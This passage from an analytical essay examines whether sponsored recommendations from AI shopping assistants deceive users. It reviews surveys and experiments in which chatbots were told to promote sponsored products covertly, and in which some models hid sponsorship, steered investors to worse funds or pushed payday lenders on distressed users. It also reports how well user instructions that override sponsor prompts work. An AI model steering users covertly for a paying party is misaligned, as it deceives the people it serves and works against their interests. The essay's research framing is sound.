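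This is probably the best survey evidence that people expect impartiality, but it is indirect. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and they can't always predict how they would react to news. The press release's headline, that people would "lose trust" if results were "sponsored", also went further than the result. "Sponsored" could include a labelled ad beside an answer that nobody had paid to change, which Harris hadn't asked about.

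PSE's respondents were more relaxed. The research firm OnePoll surveyed them between 5 and 18 March 2026, and The Green Sheet's *Consumers already accept trade-offs of ad-influenced AI shopping, PSE finds* (2026) reports the results. Given the choice, 43% were happy to use a free AI shopping assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, while 27% would rather pay for a fully impartial one. Americans were the most willing to pay, at 34%. Across the four countries, 40% said advertising would reduce their trust in AI recommendations. This share was half among those aged 55 and over, but only a third among those under 35.

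PSE concluded that consumers seem to understand that advertising biases recommendations and to have already allowed for it. If so, the sceptic is right that users know who pays. But OnePoll's question itself introduced the idea of advertising influence, by asking respondents to choose between an assistant that advertising influenced and one that it didn't. Their answers show what they would accept, but not what they believed about the assistant they were already using.

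The age gap is also open to opposite interpretations. PSE suggests that younger people grew up with algorithmic feeds and have a different standard of neutrality. Younger people might equally believe that ads appear beside an answer without changing it, and so see no reason to trust the answer less.

A user can accept ads in principle and still take a particular answer to be impartial. Suppose a user thinks that payment affects one recommendation in ten and considers this a fair exchange for a free assistant. When the user reads "I'd get the X", with nothing to suggest that anyone paid, they can still be 90% confident that nobody did. If they expect the company to label paid recommendations, the missing label will make them more confident. This user would be among PSE's 43%, and a hidden payment could still mislead them.

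Some people may accept ads only because they think the answers are impartial. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that the vast majority of consumers will accept some ads in exchange for a free service, depending partly on whether they believe the chatbot's answers "remain truly unbiased". Someone who accepts ads on that condition hasn't agreed to biased recommendations.

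### A chatbot with hidden ads

People may not notice paid influence even if they would object to it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ads that Talk Back* with a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. They recruited 200 Americans online, told them the study was about the chatbot's personality, and kept the 179 who completed it properly.

Each participant did three assigned tasks with the chatbot: writing about something that interested them, planning, and writing for work. They might review a film, organise a group event and draft a cover letter. They then did a task of their own choosing and used the chatbot freely for three minutes.

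The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with no ads, one with undisclosed ads or one with labelled ads. They built each version on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people. In the versions with ads, the software inferred a profile of the user from the conversation, chose a product related to the topic, and instructed the model to mention it "subtly and smoothly" in a positive light, with a link where possible. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a diet and exercise plan and the chatbot suggested a particular calorie-tracking app. Products came up almost eight times per conversation on average. In the labelled version, a small blue "Sponsored" link appeared in the bottom right corner of each response that contained an ad.

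Between 67% and 88% of participants in each ad group noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers seem better supported.

The label didn't help much. Of the 58 people who had the labelled version, 29 neither noticed the label nor clicked on it, according to *Ads that Talk Back*. The researchers later gave 51.7% as the share who noticed it in their slides, and their counts of how many people clicked range from two to four. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on choosing books, most participants also didn't detect that the chatbot was steering them.

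Participants then rated their chatbot. The results for GPT-4o were roughly as follows.

| Version | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| No ads | Less helpful and less credible than either version with ads |
| Undisclosed ads | Highest of all six groups for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance |
| Labelled ads | Lower than undisclosed ads on every scale |

GPT-3.5 was clumsier at advertising than GPT-4o. One participant called it "more of a salesperson", and it had trouble dropping products from the conversation when people asked it to. Participants felt most negative about the products when GPT-3.5 advertised them without disclosure, and most positive when GPT-4o did.

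Each group had about 30 people, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the chatbot and why. Of the 179 participants, 120 said they did, and the answers didn't differ significantly among the six groups (p = 0.64). Their comments about the products did differ (p < 0.001), but that test included people whose chatbot had no ads and counted those who noticed no products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the ads.

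Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the chatbot's responses were "impartial and unbiased", whether they were neutral, and whether they were opinionated. They combined these ratings into a neutrality score, which was lower for responses rated as opinionated. It was the only one of their scales on which they didn't report that GPT-4o with undisclosed ads came first. However, the three ratings didn't agree closely. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a scale agree, was 0.42, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. This isn't surprising, because a response like "I'd get the X" is opinionated even if it is impartial.

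Participants' own comments are more informative. One who spotted the ads said it was fairly obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". Another thought of chatbots as informational or educational, like a library or a school, and felt that ads made them less so. A few thought ads could be useful in a grocery store's chatbot that told customers what the store sold. These comments fit the role view well, since advertising seemed objectionable in a general-purpose chatbot but reasonable in a shop's. However, they came from a handful of people, after the researchers had raised the subject of advertising.

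About 18 participants asked the chatbot about its ads. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. The participant complained that it had lied and had tried to mislead them with something "technically true". The denial may have been accurate, because the ads were simulated and no brand was paying.

The experiment shows that people can read promotional answers without realising it, and trust the chatbot that gave them. It doesn't show that they inferred anything about payment from the answers. Few of the assigned tasks called for a product recommendation, and a brand name in a cover letter isn't advice about what to buy. All the participants used a general-purpose chatbot, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would have reacted differently to a clerk or a shop's bot.

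### The machine heuristic

Some of this trust may have nothing to do with the assistant's role. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 that people apply a *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that a machine's output is objective because machines have no feelings or ideology. Someone using it sees a sign that a machine produced the answer and assumes, without much further thought, that the answer is precise and impartial. This belief has some basis when applied to the software itself, which doesn't benefit from a commission, but the company that configures the assistant can, and the heuristic draws attention away from the company.

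In an experiment that Sundar and Jinyoung Kim published in 2019, people bought a plane ticket through an online agent. Those who believed strongly in the machine heuristic were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a person. Belief in the heuristic varied, so it can't explain everyone's trust.

In experiments published in 2023, Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek found that people responded better to a disappointing offer from an AI agent than to the same offer from a human in the same role, apparently because they thought the AI's intentions were less selfish. If this holds for recommendations, shoppers may be less suspicious of a shop's bot than of a clerk, even though both work for the shop.

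More recent research on chatbots is consistent with the heuristic but doesn't isolate its effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, though their donations didn't differ. But the chatbots also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so people may have been responding to better arguments rather than to the fact that a machine was making them.

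Participants in that experiment also found the chatbots more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. People may still trust a flatterer more because they don't see agreement as bias when it favours them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of chatbots that side with their users, some participants said, without being asked, that the AI was objective. One praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory because it missed anyone who thought the AI objective but didn't mention it.

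People can also set the heuristic aside when they think about who runs the machine. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people in Britain search for laptops with an experimental chatbot that could explain its rankings. One found its answers "transparent and fair" and saw no agenda in them, but two others said a commercial version might steer them toward more expensive laptops. The sample is too small to show how common either reaction is, but the two sceptics show that a person can judge the same chatbot differently after imagining it in a seller's role.

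Why users trust an assistant affects what its recommendation implies. If they think it is impartial just because it is a machine, they would think so whatever it said, and "I'd get the X" doesn't add to that belief. A company that took hidden payments would still be exploiting the belief, but the recommendation itself wouldn't have implied impartiality.

### A study that could separate the views

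A better study would hold the recommendation constant, vary who gives it and ask people what it conveyed. Participants would all read the same short exchange, in which a commuter describes a $100 budget and a noisy train and gets the reply "I'd get the X", with two sentences of reasons. The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups. Four groups would each be told a different source for the recommendation: a friend, a store clerk, a general-purpose assistant or a shop's bot. The fifth wouldn't be told the source. Because the four sources include a human adviser and seller and a machine adviser and seller, the study could separate the effect of role from the effect of being a machine.

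To test whether a recommendation itself suggests that nobody paid the speaker or people assume this anyway, half of each group would read a reply without a recommendation, such as "The X weighs 250 grams and costs $90." If people are just as sure after this reply that nobody paid the speaker, they already assumed it. If they are surer after reading the recommendation, it and not just their prior assumption contributed to that belief.

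The order of the questions would matter, because participants in the hidden-ads experiment became more negative once the researchers asked about products and ads. The study should therefore begin with an open question about what the speaker told the commuter or suggested to them. Participants would then say, for each of several statements, whether they believed it and whether the reply conveyed it:

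- The X is a decent choice for this commuter.
- The speaker knows of nothing that would suit the commuter better.
- No payment affected the speaker's choice.
- The X comes in blue.

The statement about colour is meant to catch people who agree with everything. Finally, participants would say who they thought the speaker was, since some will miss even a clear label.

The statement about payment is the one that divides the views.

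| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Most people say the recommendation conveyed it, even when they don't know who is speaking | Recommendations imply best judgment by default |
| Few people say so for any speaker, or belief is no stronger after the recommendation than after the factual reply | No such message is implied |
| Many say so for the friend and the assistant, but few for the clerk and the shop's bot | The speaker's role decides |
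| Many believe it of both machines and few of both people, whichever reply they read | The machine heuristic explains the trust |

Someone who thinks an assistant's recommendation implies its best judgment and someone who thinks this depends on the speaker's role would both predict a high figure for the assistant, so that figure alone wouldn't settle much. Their predictions would differ for the unidentified speaker. The sceptic's position would be strongest if people often believed that nobody had paid for the recommendation but rarely said that the reply conveyed this.

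The study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% in one group and 60% in another, at the usual 5% significance level. Five speakers and two replies make ten groups, or roughly 3,900 people, slightly fewer than PSE surveyed. With groups of 30, as in the hidden-ads experiment, the study could reliably detect only a difference at least as large as 50% versus 83%.

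This study would be close to the copy test that Sayyed wants the FTC to rely on. But if Saul's reading of Grice is right, a majority can be wrong about what a recommendation implies, for example because they rely on the machine heuristic. The FTC also doesn't need to show that a claim misleads a majority to show that it is deceptive. Researchers would need to repeat the study, because people who have spent a year seeing ads in ChatGPT may expect something different from people who have never seen one.

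## Whether knowing of a commercial interest changes what people do

The role view depends on people discounting a recommendation when they know the speaker is selling, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. If they do, a company could make biased recommendations fairly harmless by being open about who pays. Researchers have tested this by disclosing a chatbot's commercial interest to some people but not to others. In two large experiments from 2026, the disclosure made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

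### A bank's chatbot and two index funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave 2,300 online participants a choice that had a right answer. The participants played investors. In each of six periods, they received 100 units of play money, convertible into pounds, and decided how many to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index and differed only in their fees. Provider A took 2 units from each period's investment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

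Someone who invests x units per period ends up with a sum proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 in fund A and (x − 6) × 0.97 in fund B. The two sums are equal when x is about 66.7, so an investor who puts in 45 units does better with A (39.1 against 37.8) and one who puts in 100 does better with B (91.2 against 89.2), however the index moves. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

Other investors chatted with an adviser before choosing a fund. In two groups, the adviser was a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It had information on the fees and the investor's amount, and the researchers randomly picked which provider it had to promote. They instructed it to steer people subtly and never reveal that it was committed to one provider. They told one group simply that it was an AI adviser. They told the other group that it belonged to their bank, and that another participant,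 playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose.

In two other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned provider. Investors in these groups also knew that the adviser could earn a bonus. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but 200 said they worked as financial advisers.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
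|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described professional, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

When the chatbot with no disclosed interest promoted the worse fund, it cut the share of correct choices by 29 percentage points compared with no advice. Disclosing the bank's interest reduced that drop by less than one point. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as much as 9 points, which would still leave about two-thirds of the drop.

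Because the researchers chose the promoted fund at random, the chatbot's recommendation contained no information about which fund was better. An investor who knew this would have ignored the recommendation and used only the chatbot's explanation of the fees. Competence didn't protect investors either. Those who had put in 67 units or more chose correctly 88% of the time on their own, but only 48% of the time when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund to them.

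The disclosure was fairly weak. The researchers didn't tell investors which fund paid the bonus, so investors couldn't be sure which way to adjust for the bias, though they might have guessed that a bank's chatbot would promote whatever paid the bank. The information also came in the instructions, before the chat began, and the researchers didn't test it in either comprehension question, so some investors may have forgotten it. Investors also had little to lose. Given the fund's expected returns, someone who put in all 100 units and chose the worse provider lost only about 6 pence on average. People might be more careful when more money is at stake, as with their pensions.

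The human advisers swayed people less than the bank's chatbot did. The experiment can't establish whether people discount a human seller more than a machine, because it had no group whose human adviser kept the bonus secret. The ordinary participants may also have been worse at arguing, since the professionals who promoted the worse fund did almost as much damage as the chatbots.

Greubel and colleagues also had a language model rate each conversation for persuasiveness, with the adviser's identity hidden. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. After the researchers controlled for these ratings, the chatbots' advantage shrank from 12 points to about 2, although it was 6 points when they also controlled for features of the language such as tone. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people followed the chatbots at least partly because their arguments were better.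 If so, a notice about the chatbot's owner would have had limited effect, since it contains no counterarguments.

### Labels on sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested a stronger disclosure in a setting more like a real shop. Three Princeton researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book if nothing had influenced them.

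Some participants chose a book using an ordinary search page, and the others chose one by talking to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the same choice again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Fall in the share keeping the book after the debriefing |
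|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22% | 12% | 1 point |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first but describing all books neutrally | 27% | 11% | 3 points |
| Chatbot told to push sponsored books and not disclose this | 61% | 22% | 5 points |
| The same persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 40% | 5 points |
| Chatbot told to push sponsored books without arousing suspicion | 41% | 15% | 5 points |

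Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people, in which case the share choosing a sponsored book more than doubled. The warning and labels reduced that share by about 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.47 after correcting for the number of comparisons). Even if the true reduction were twice as large, participants would still have chosen sponsored books far more than 20% of the time.

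The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so differences between the two groups of participants could have hidden some of the label's effect. But the February test began on the day OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT. If that affected participants, it should have made them more alert to sponsorship.

In the 179-person experiment with hidden ads, about half the participants overlooked a small "Sponsored" link. In another experiment, researchers warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, yet 60% still said they had noticed no bias. Those who noticed bias were good at identifying the sponsored books. The researchers suggest that people registered the label without applying it to what the chatbot told them. Someone could also see the label and honestly say they noticed no bias because they considered the recommendation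 fair.

The chatbots' methods help explain why labels did so little. The unlabelled version added caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. It also gave many unsponsored books flat descriptions that offered little reason to read them. The labelled version behaved almost identically. These two behaviours predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any of the ways the chatbots praised sponsored books. A "Sponsored" label might lead readers to discount the praise for that book. But it gives them no reason to doubt a lukewarm description of the unlabelled book next to it, so they would have to distrust the whole list to correct for the bias.

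After the debriefing, the share of the labelled group keeping their book fell from about 39% to 34%, a net loss of roughly one in eight keepers. This group already knew that some books were sponsored, but its share fell as much as in the groups that hadn't known. The debriefing must therefore have told them something else, perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, or that the researchers regarded this as manipulation.

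Before the debriefing, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often people kept their books, and most of those who had kept them still kept them afterward. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can steer choices despite a label, but not that the buyers were worse off. The index-fund experiment provides evidence of a loss, though with a weaker disclosure.

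### Evidence that people do react to a profit motive

Farmer and Harding (2026) found further support for the role view's assumption. According to Tannenbaum's summary, explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products that an AI recommends, relative to those a human recommends. This also counts against the idea that people always think of machines as disinterested.

The finding is compatible with the other two experiments because it concerns a different decision. Suppose a commuter would have paid $100 for the X but offers only $90 after learning that its maker pays the assistant. If the Y is worth $85 to them and both pairs cost $80, they will still buy the X, even though they have discounted the recommendation. The investors and book readers couldn't express suspicion by offering less. The nearest equivalent was the choice between the book and a dollar, which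 the debriefing affected but the labels didn't.

People may also follow a chatbot's recommendations even when they distrust it. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items. The chatbot users reported less trust than the searchers and found the task harder, but they spent more. With the steering version, they spent over €1 more on average, for products with similar customer ratings. Nobody told the shoppers about the steering, so the experiment didn't test disclosure. But it suggests that a warning could lower trust, as intended, without changing spending much.

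A blunt notice can change behaviour a great deal. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls that a voice bot made to more than 6,000 customers of a financial company. Purchases fell by almost 80% when the bot announced at the start that it was a machine. But the announcement was about the caller's identity rather than a commercial interest. It also gave customers an easy opportunity to end an unwanted call, whereas the headphones buyer has asked for advice and wants to hear it.

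People also seem to care about impartiality when they can choose an adviser in advance. Schleef (2026) let participants pay to choose between a recommendation algorithm that served only their interests and a biased one. The amounts varied widely, but on average people were willing to pay for the unbiased algorithm. Knowing about a commercial interest may therefore help people more in choosing an adviser than in resisting one whose arguments they are already reading.

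### Human advisers who disclose their conflicts

Psychologists found problems with disclosure long before chatbots gave shopping advice. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

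Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their guesses less accurate and earned the advisers more money.

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, as Crawford and Sobel's clerk would. They may also feel morally licensed to mislead people who have been warned. The researchers found the perverse effect again in experiments published in 2011.

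In experiments that Sunita Sah published with Loewenstein and Cain in 2013, people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to take the advice because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

Disclosure isn't always harmful. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported that advisers in their experiment didn't become less honest when the other person knew their interests. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure could help when people were able to punish biased advisers. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it led many to avoid it.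 These findings suggest that disclosure works better when it gives advisers a reason to behave well than when it relies on listeners to correct for the bias.

Some of this should carry over to assistants. A chatbot presumably doesn't need moral licence, and users have little reason to worry about offending it. But the people who decide how forcefully it promotes products might feel that a label gives them licence to go further. If a company introduced "Sponsored" labels and then let its assistant promote the labelled products more forcefully, users could end up worse off than before. Neither chatbot experiment could detect this, because the researchers fixed the instructions in advance. Fear of losing users could lead a company to hold back, as long as users can leave and would find out about the bias.

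### What a user can do by rewording the request

A user who suspects bias can also try to change the recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested short additions to a user's request on 12 language models. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions to favour three sponsoring airlines. The model chose between two flights to Mumbai on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The table shows how often the models recommended the expensive flight.

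| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two older OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| "Act as my independent travel advisor", not the site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

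Asking for a table worked best, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Since the sponsored flight always cost about twice as much, the user had in effect already made the choice. This approach wouldn't help a commuter who wants to know which headphones block the most noise and has no simple rule for finding out. The company may also control which products the assistant can put in its table, whereas the model here was always given the cheaper flight as an option.

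Asking the assistant to disregard sponsors is a better test of whether a user can restore impartial advice, and it worked almost as well. Asking for an "independent" adviser worked least well, so users can't rely on that request to get impartial advice. Some models apparently treated the request as role-play and kept following the site's instructions, and one recommended the sponsored flight about as often as before.

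All of these methods require the user to suspect a bias before accepting the advice. In most versions of the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed a bias, even afterwards. People in difficulty may also be the least likely to try these methods. In another test, a user described being in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs.

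Companies could make the correction themselves, but an instruction alone may not be enough. When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests but left the sponsorship in place, it still recommended the expensive flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. The researchers didn't test whether real customers would think to use prompts like these.

### Cancelling a message without cancelling its effect

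Suppose an assistant tells a commuter, "The X's maker pays us. I'd get the X because it's light, it folds flat, and people with your commute love it." The first sentence cancels any implication that the recommendation is impartial, but the commuter may still buy the X as readily as if the assistant hadn't mentioned the payment.

This can happen because cancellation changes what a listener is entitled to conclude, while influence concerns what the listener then does. When a judge tells a jury to disregard a remark, the jurors are no longer allowed to rely on it, but they have still heard it. Similarly, the commuter has still read that the X folds flat and has read nothing encouraging about the Y.

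A notice can leave a recommendation's influence intact in several different ways:

- The user doesn't see the notice, or forgets it before choosing.
- The user sees it but doesn't connect it with the advice, as the researchers suspect happened in the book experiment.
- The user discounts the advice, but by too little, like the people estimating the coins.
- The user discounts it by the right amount and still has good reason to follow it.

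The last possibility means that people who still follow a recommendation after learning of a commercial interest aren't always making a mistake. The informed commuter follows a biased seller's advice because the two pairs cost the same. Someone who picks a sponsored novel because the description appeals to them may be acting just as sensibly. The investors' situation was different because the promoted fund was worse half the time and the advice didn't help them tell when.

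These results weaken the assumption that bias is harmless in someone who is openly selling because buyers will allow for it. They also make purchases poor evidence of what people think a recommendation implies, since a buyer who understood the notice may act just like one who missed it. The results are still consistent with the role view's account of what a clerk or a shop's bot implies, because listeners can fail to act on what they know.

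### Whether the remaining wrong is deception

One view is that a company is still deceiving people who follow its assistant's harmful, biased advice despite a notice meant to remove the implied claim of impartiality. A notice cancels that claim only if users can be expected to take it in. A company that knows from its own tests that most users overlook its label, or don't connect it with the advice, can't claim that those users know about its commercial interest. If they still think the recommendation is impartial, and the company relies on that, it is knowingly profiting from a false belief that its assistant helped to create.

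The company may also be deceiving people about the product. An investor whom the bank's chatbot persuaded to buy the worse fund probably believed it was the better one. The chatbot's instructions were meant to produce that false belief, and disclosing the bank's bonus does not correct it. Likewise, a clerk who leads a shopper to think that the more expensive headphones will cost less in the long run has deceived them, even if the shopper knows the clerk earns a commission.

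The other answer is that the wrong is something other than deception. A reader might see the label, understand that the chatbot is promoting the book for money, and believe nothing false about it. The chatbot praises this book at length and describes the others accurately but without enthusiasm, and the reader picks the sponsored one. On the traditional definition, nobody has deceived this reader, even if the chatbot's descriptions influenced the choice. Zac and Gal draw a similar distinction, writing that conversational recommenders work through "exposure and framing rather than deception in the narrow sense".

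In the US, the FTC can treat some of these practices as *unfair*, even if they deceive nobody, when they cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that buyers can avoid the harm by reading the label. But in the experiments, many people who had the information made the same choices as people who didn't.

A commuter might instead accuse the assistant of disloyalty. That charge fits an assistant better than a clerk, who never undertook to serve the shopper's interests. If a company offers its assistant as an adviser and then has it favour a paying brand, it has failed the user even if the user knew about the payment. Zac and Gal want lawmakers to consider giving AI intermediaries duties like a trustee's. Financial regulation already imposes some duties of this kind. Under EU rules, Greubel and colleagues explain,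 a firm that gives investment advice must act in the client's best interests even after disclosing that its advice isn't independent. In the United States, brokers can't satisfy the equivalent rule for ordinary customers through disclosure alone.

Both answers can be right, for different users of the same assistant. A user who missed the label may be deceived, while one who read it may have a complaint only about unfairness or disloyalty. Another may have no complaint because they got a book they wanted and knew why the chatbot recommended it.

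A clearer notice might solve the problem if it is a false belief about who paid, but if it is disloyalty, the company has to change the recommendation. Greubel and colleagues propose a rule for finance that would require such a change. Under it, a firm shouldn't recommend a product when an equivalent one would always leave the client better off, unless the firm documents a reason specific to that client. Applied to shopping, the rule would stop an assistant from sending the commuter to a partner shop that charges $20 more for the same headphones on the same terms. It wouldn't decide between the X and the Y, where each is better in some respects and a paid preference is much harder to prove.

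## Which sponsored recommendations deceive, case by case

A buyer who learns that someone paid for the assistant to recommend the X may feel deceived, but the payment alone doesn't show that they were. Four questions help to decide:

1. What did the recommendation imply, coming from a speaker in that role?
2. Was the implied message false?
3. Did anyone intend users to believe the falsehood, or know that they believed it and leave it uncorrected?
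4. Did the false belief bear on the user's choice?

If the recommendation implied something false and someone intended or knew about this, it deceived the buyer. If nobody intended or knew about it, the recommendation misled the buyer without deceiving them. If it implied nothing false, the buyer may still have a complaint, but it will be about unfairness or disloyalty.

American consumer law doesn't require an intent to deceive, but the FTC acts only on claims likely to affect a buyer's decision. The traditional philosophical definition of deception has no such limit, so it also includes trivial deceptions, such as a clerk's lie about his age.

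### What each view takes a recommendation to imply

The three views differ only on what a recommendation implies. The table applies each view to an assistant, a shop's bot and a sponsored agent, each telling a commuter, "I'd get the X."

| View | General-purpose assistant | Branded shopping bot | Sponsored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation implies best judgment | It chose the X on the commuter's interests alone | The same, unless the shop's name cancels this | The same, unless the label cancels this |
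| No such message is implied | It knows of nothing that would suit the commuter better | It knows of nothing better in the shop | It knows of nothing better in the advertiser's range |
| The speaker's role decides | It chose the X on the commuter's interests alone | The X is the best fit the shop sells | The X suits the commuter, and the advertiser wants to sell it |

This disagreement affects fewer cases than one might expect. If a payment leads an assistant to recommend the X to someone it thinks the Y would serve better, the sceptic agrees that the recommendation implied something false, because the assistant knew of something better. The sceptic disagrees only when the payment broke a tie, changed the tone, or made no difference to the result. Someone who thinks recommendations imply best judgment by default will usually agree with the role view about a shop's bot, since the shop's name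 is at the top of the page. The verdicts below follow the role view and mention the sceptic where the disagreement matters.

### An experiment with sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic cases to apply the questions to. It uses Grice's maxims and advertising law to identify seven ways a chatbot might put a sponsor ahead of a user, and tests 23 language models for them.

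Most of the tests used the flight-booking set-up that Maier and colleagues later borrowed. In it, a booking site's chatbot can offer a traveller a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so sponsored flights were no better on average than the others. They also gave the model a detail about the traveller, such as that they were a neurosurgeon or worked in fast food.

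In one test the model suggested a flight. In another, the traveller had already asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and how it described it. The last two tests did not involve a booking site. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services. In the other, a person short of money asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders.

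| What the model might do for a sponsor | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Recommend the dearer sponsored flight | 18 of 23 did so more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time |
| Bring up the sponsored flight when the user has chosen another | GPT-5.1 did so in up to 94% of trials |
| Describe the sponsored flight more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did |
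| Leave out its price | 21% on average, mostly because of weaker models |
| Leave out that it is sponsored | 65% on average |
| Promote a paid service for a task the model can do itself | Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies, and GPT-5.1 never did |
| Promote a harmful product | All the models tested did so more than 60% of the time, except Claude Opus 4.5, which almost never did |

The averages for leaving out price and sponsorship come from the first version of the study, published in April 2026, and count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's cost, duration or stops, so if these models misled travellers, they did it through what they chose, emphasised and left out.

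The figure for hidden sponsorship is less certain than the rest because it depends on what counts as clear disclosure, which the researchers had a language model decide. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to different judging models, GPT-4o classified 33% of them as hiding sponsorship, and an open-weight model classified 5% that way. These percentages are lower than 65% partly because they include replies that never mentioned the sponsored flight. In an early run, the judge was also given the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and it classified the sponsorship as disclosed in almost every case, though the traveller would have seen nothing about it.

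Developers have also replaced the models in the study with newer ones, which may behave differently. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship. They judged few of GPT-6 Astra's reports deceptive, and none of the Claude Opus 5 reports they could decide on. But they checked whether agents reported their own actions truthfully, which is different from recommending a product fairly.

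### Whether a booking site's bot owes users an assistant's loyalty

Wu and colleagues hold every chatbot to the same standard. They want both the companies that develop models and the websites that use them to prove that their chatbots "are willing to put users first". Someone who thinks the speaker's role matters will object that most of their tests were of a branded shopping bot rather than an assistant. The instructions placed the model "on a flight booking website", and one version called it a customer service agent. Customers don't expect a shop's staff to disregard the shop's sales, so although Grok 4.1 Fast favoured sponsors 83% of the time, it doesn't follow that it deceived 83% of travellers.

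Unlike a shop that sells its own brand, a booking site offers tickets from many airlines, and people use it to compare them. They expect the site to try to make a sale, but probably not to take money for favoring one airline over another. Such a payment is like the clerk's special bonus from the maker of the X.

The recommendation also seems misleading even if it implied only that the flight was the best fit on the site. In these tests, the site had a flight at half the price on a similar schedule, and the travellers had mentioned nothing that would make the more expensive one better. The recommendation could be defensible if the page showed both flights with their prices, because the traveller would then see the cheaper option. The experiment had no such page, so its results apply to sites where the customer sees only the conversation.

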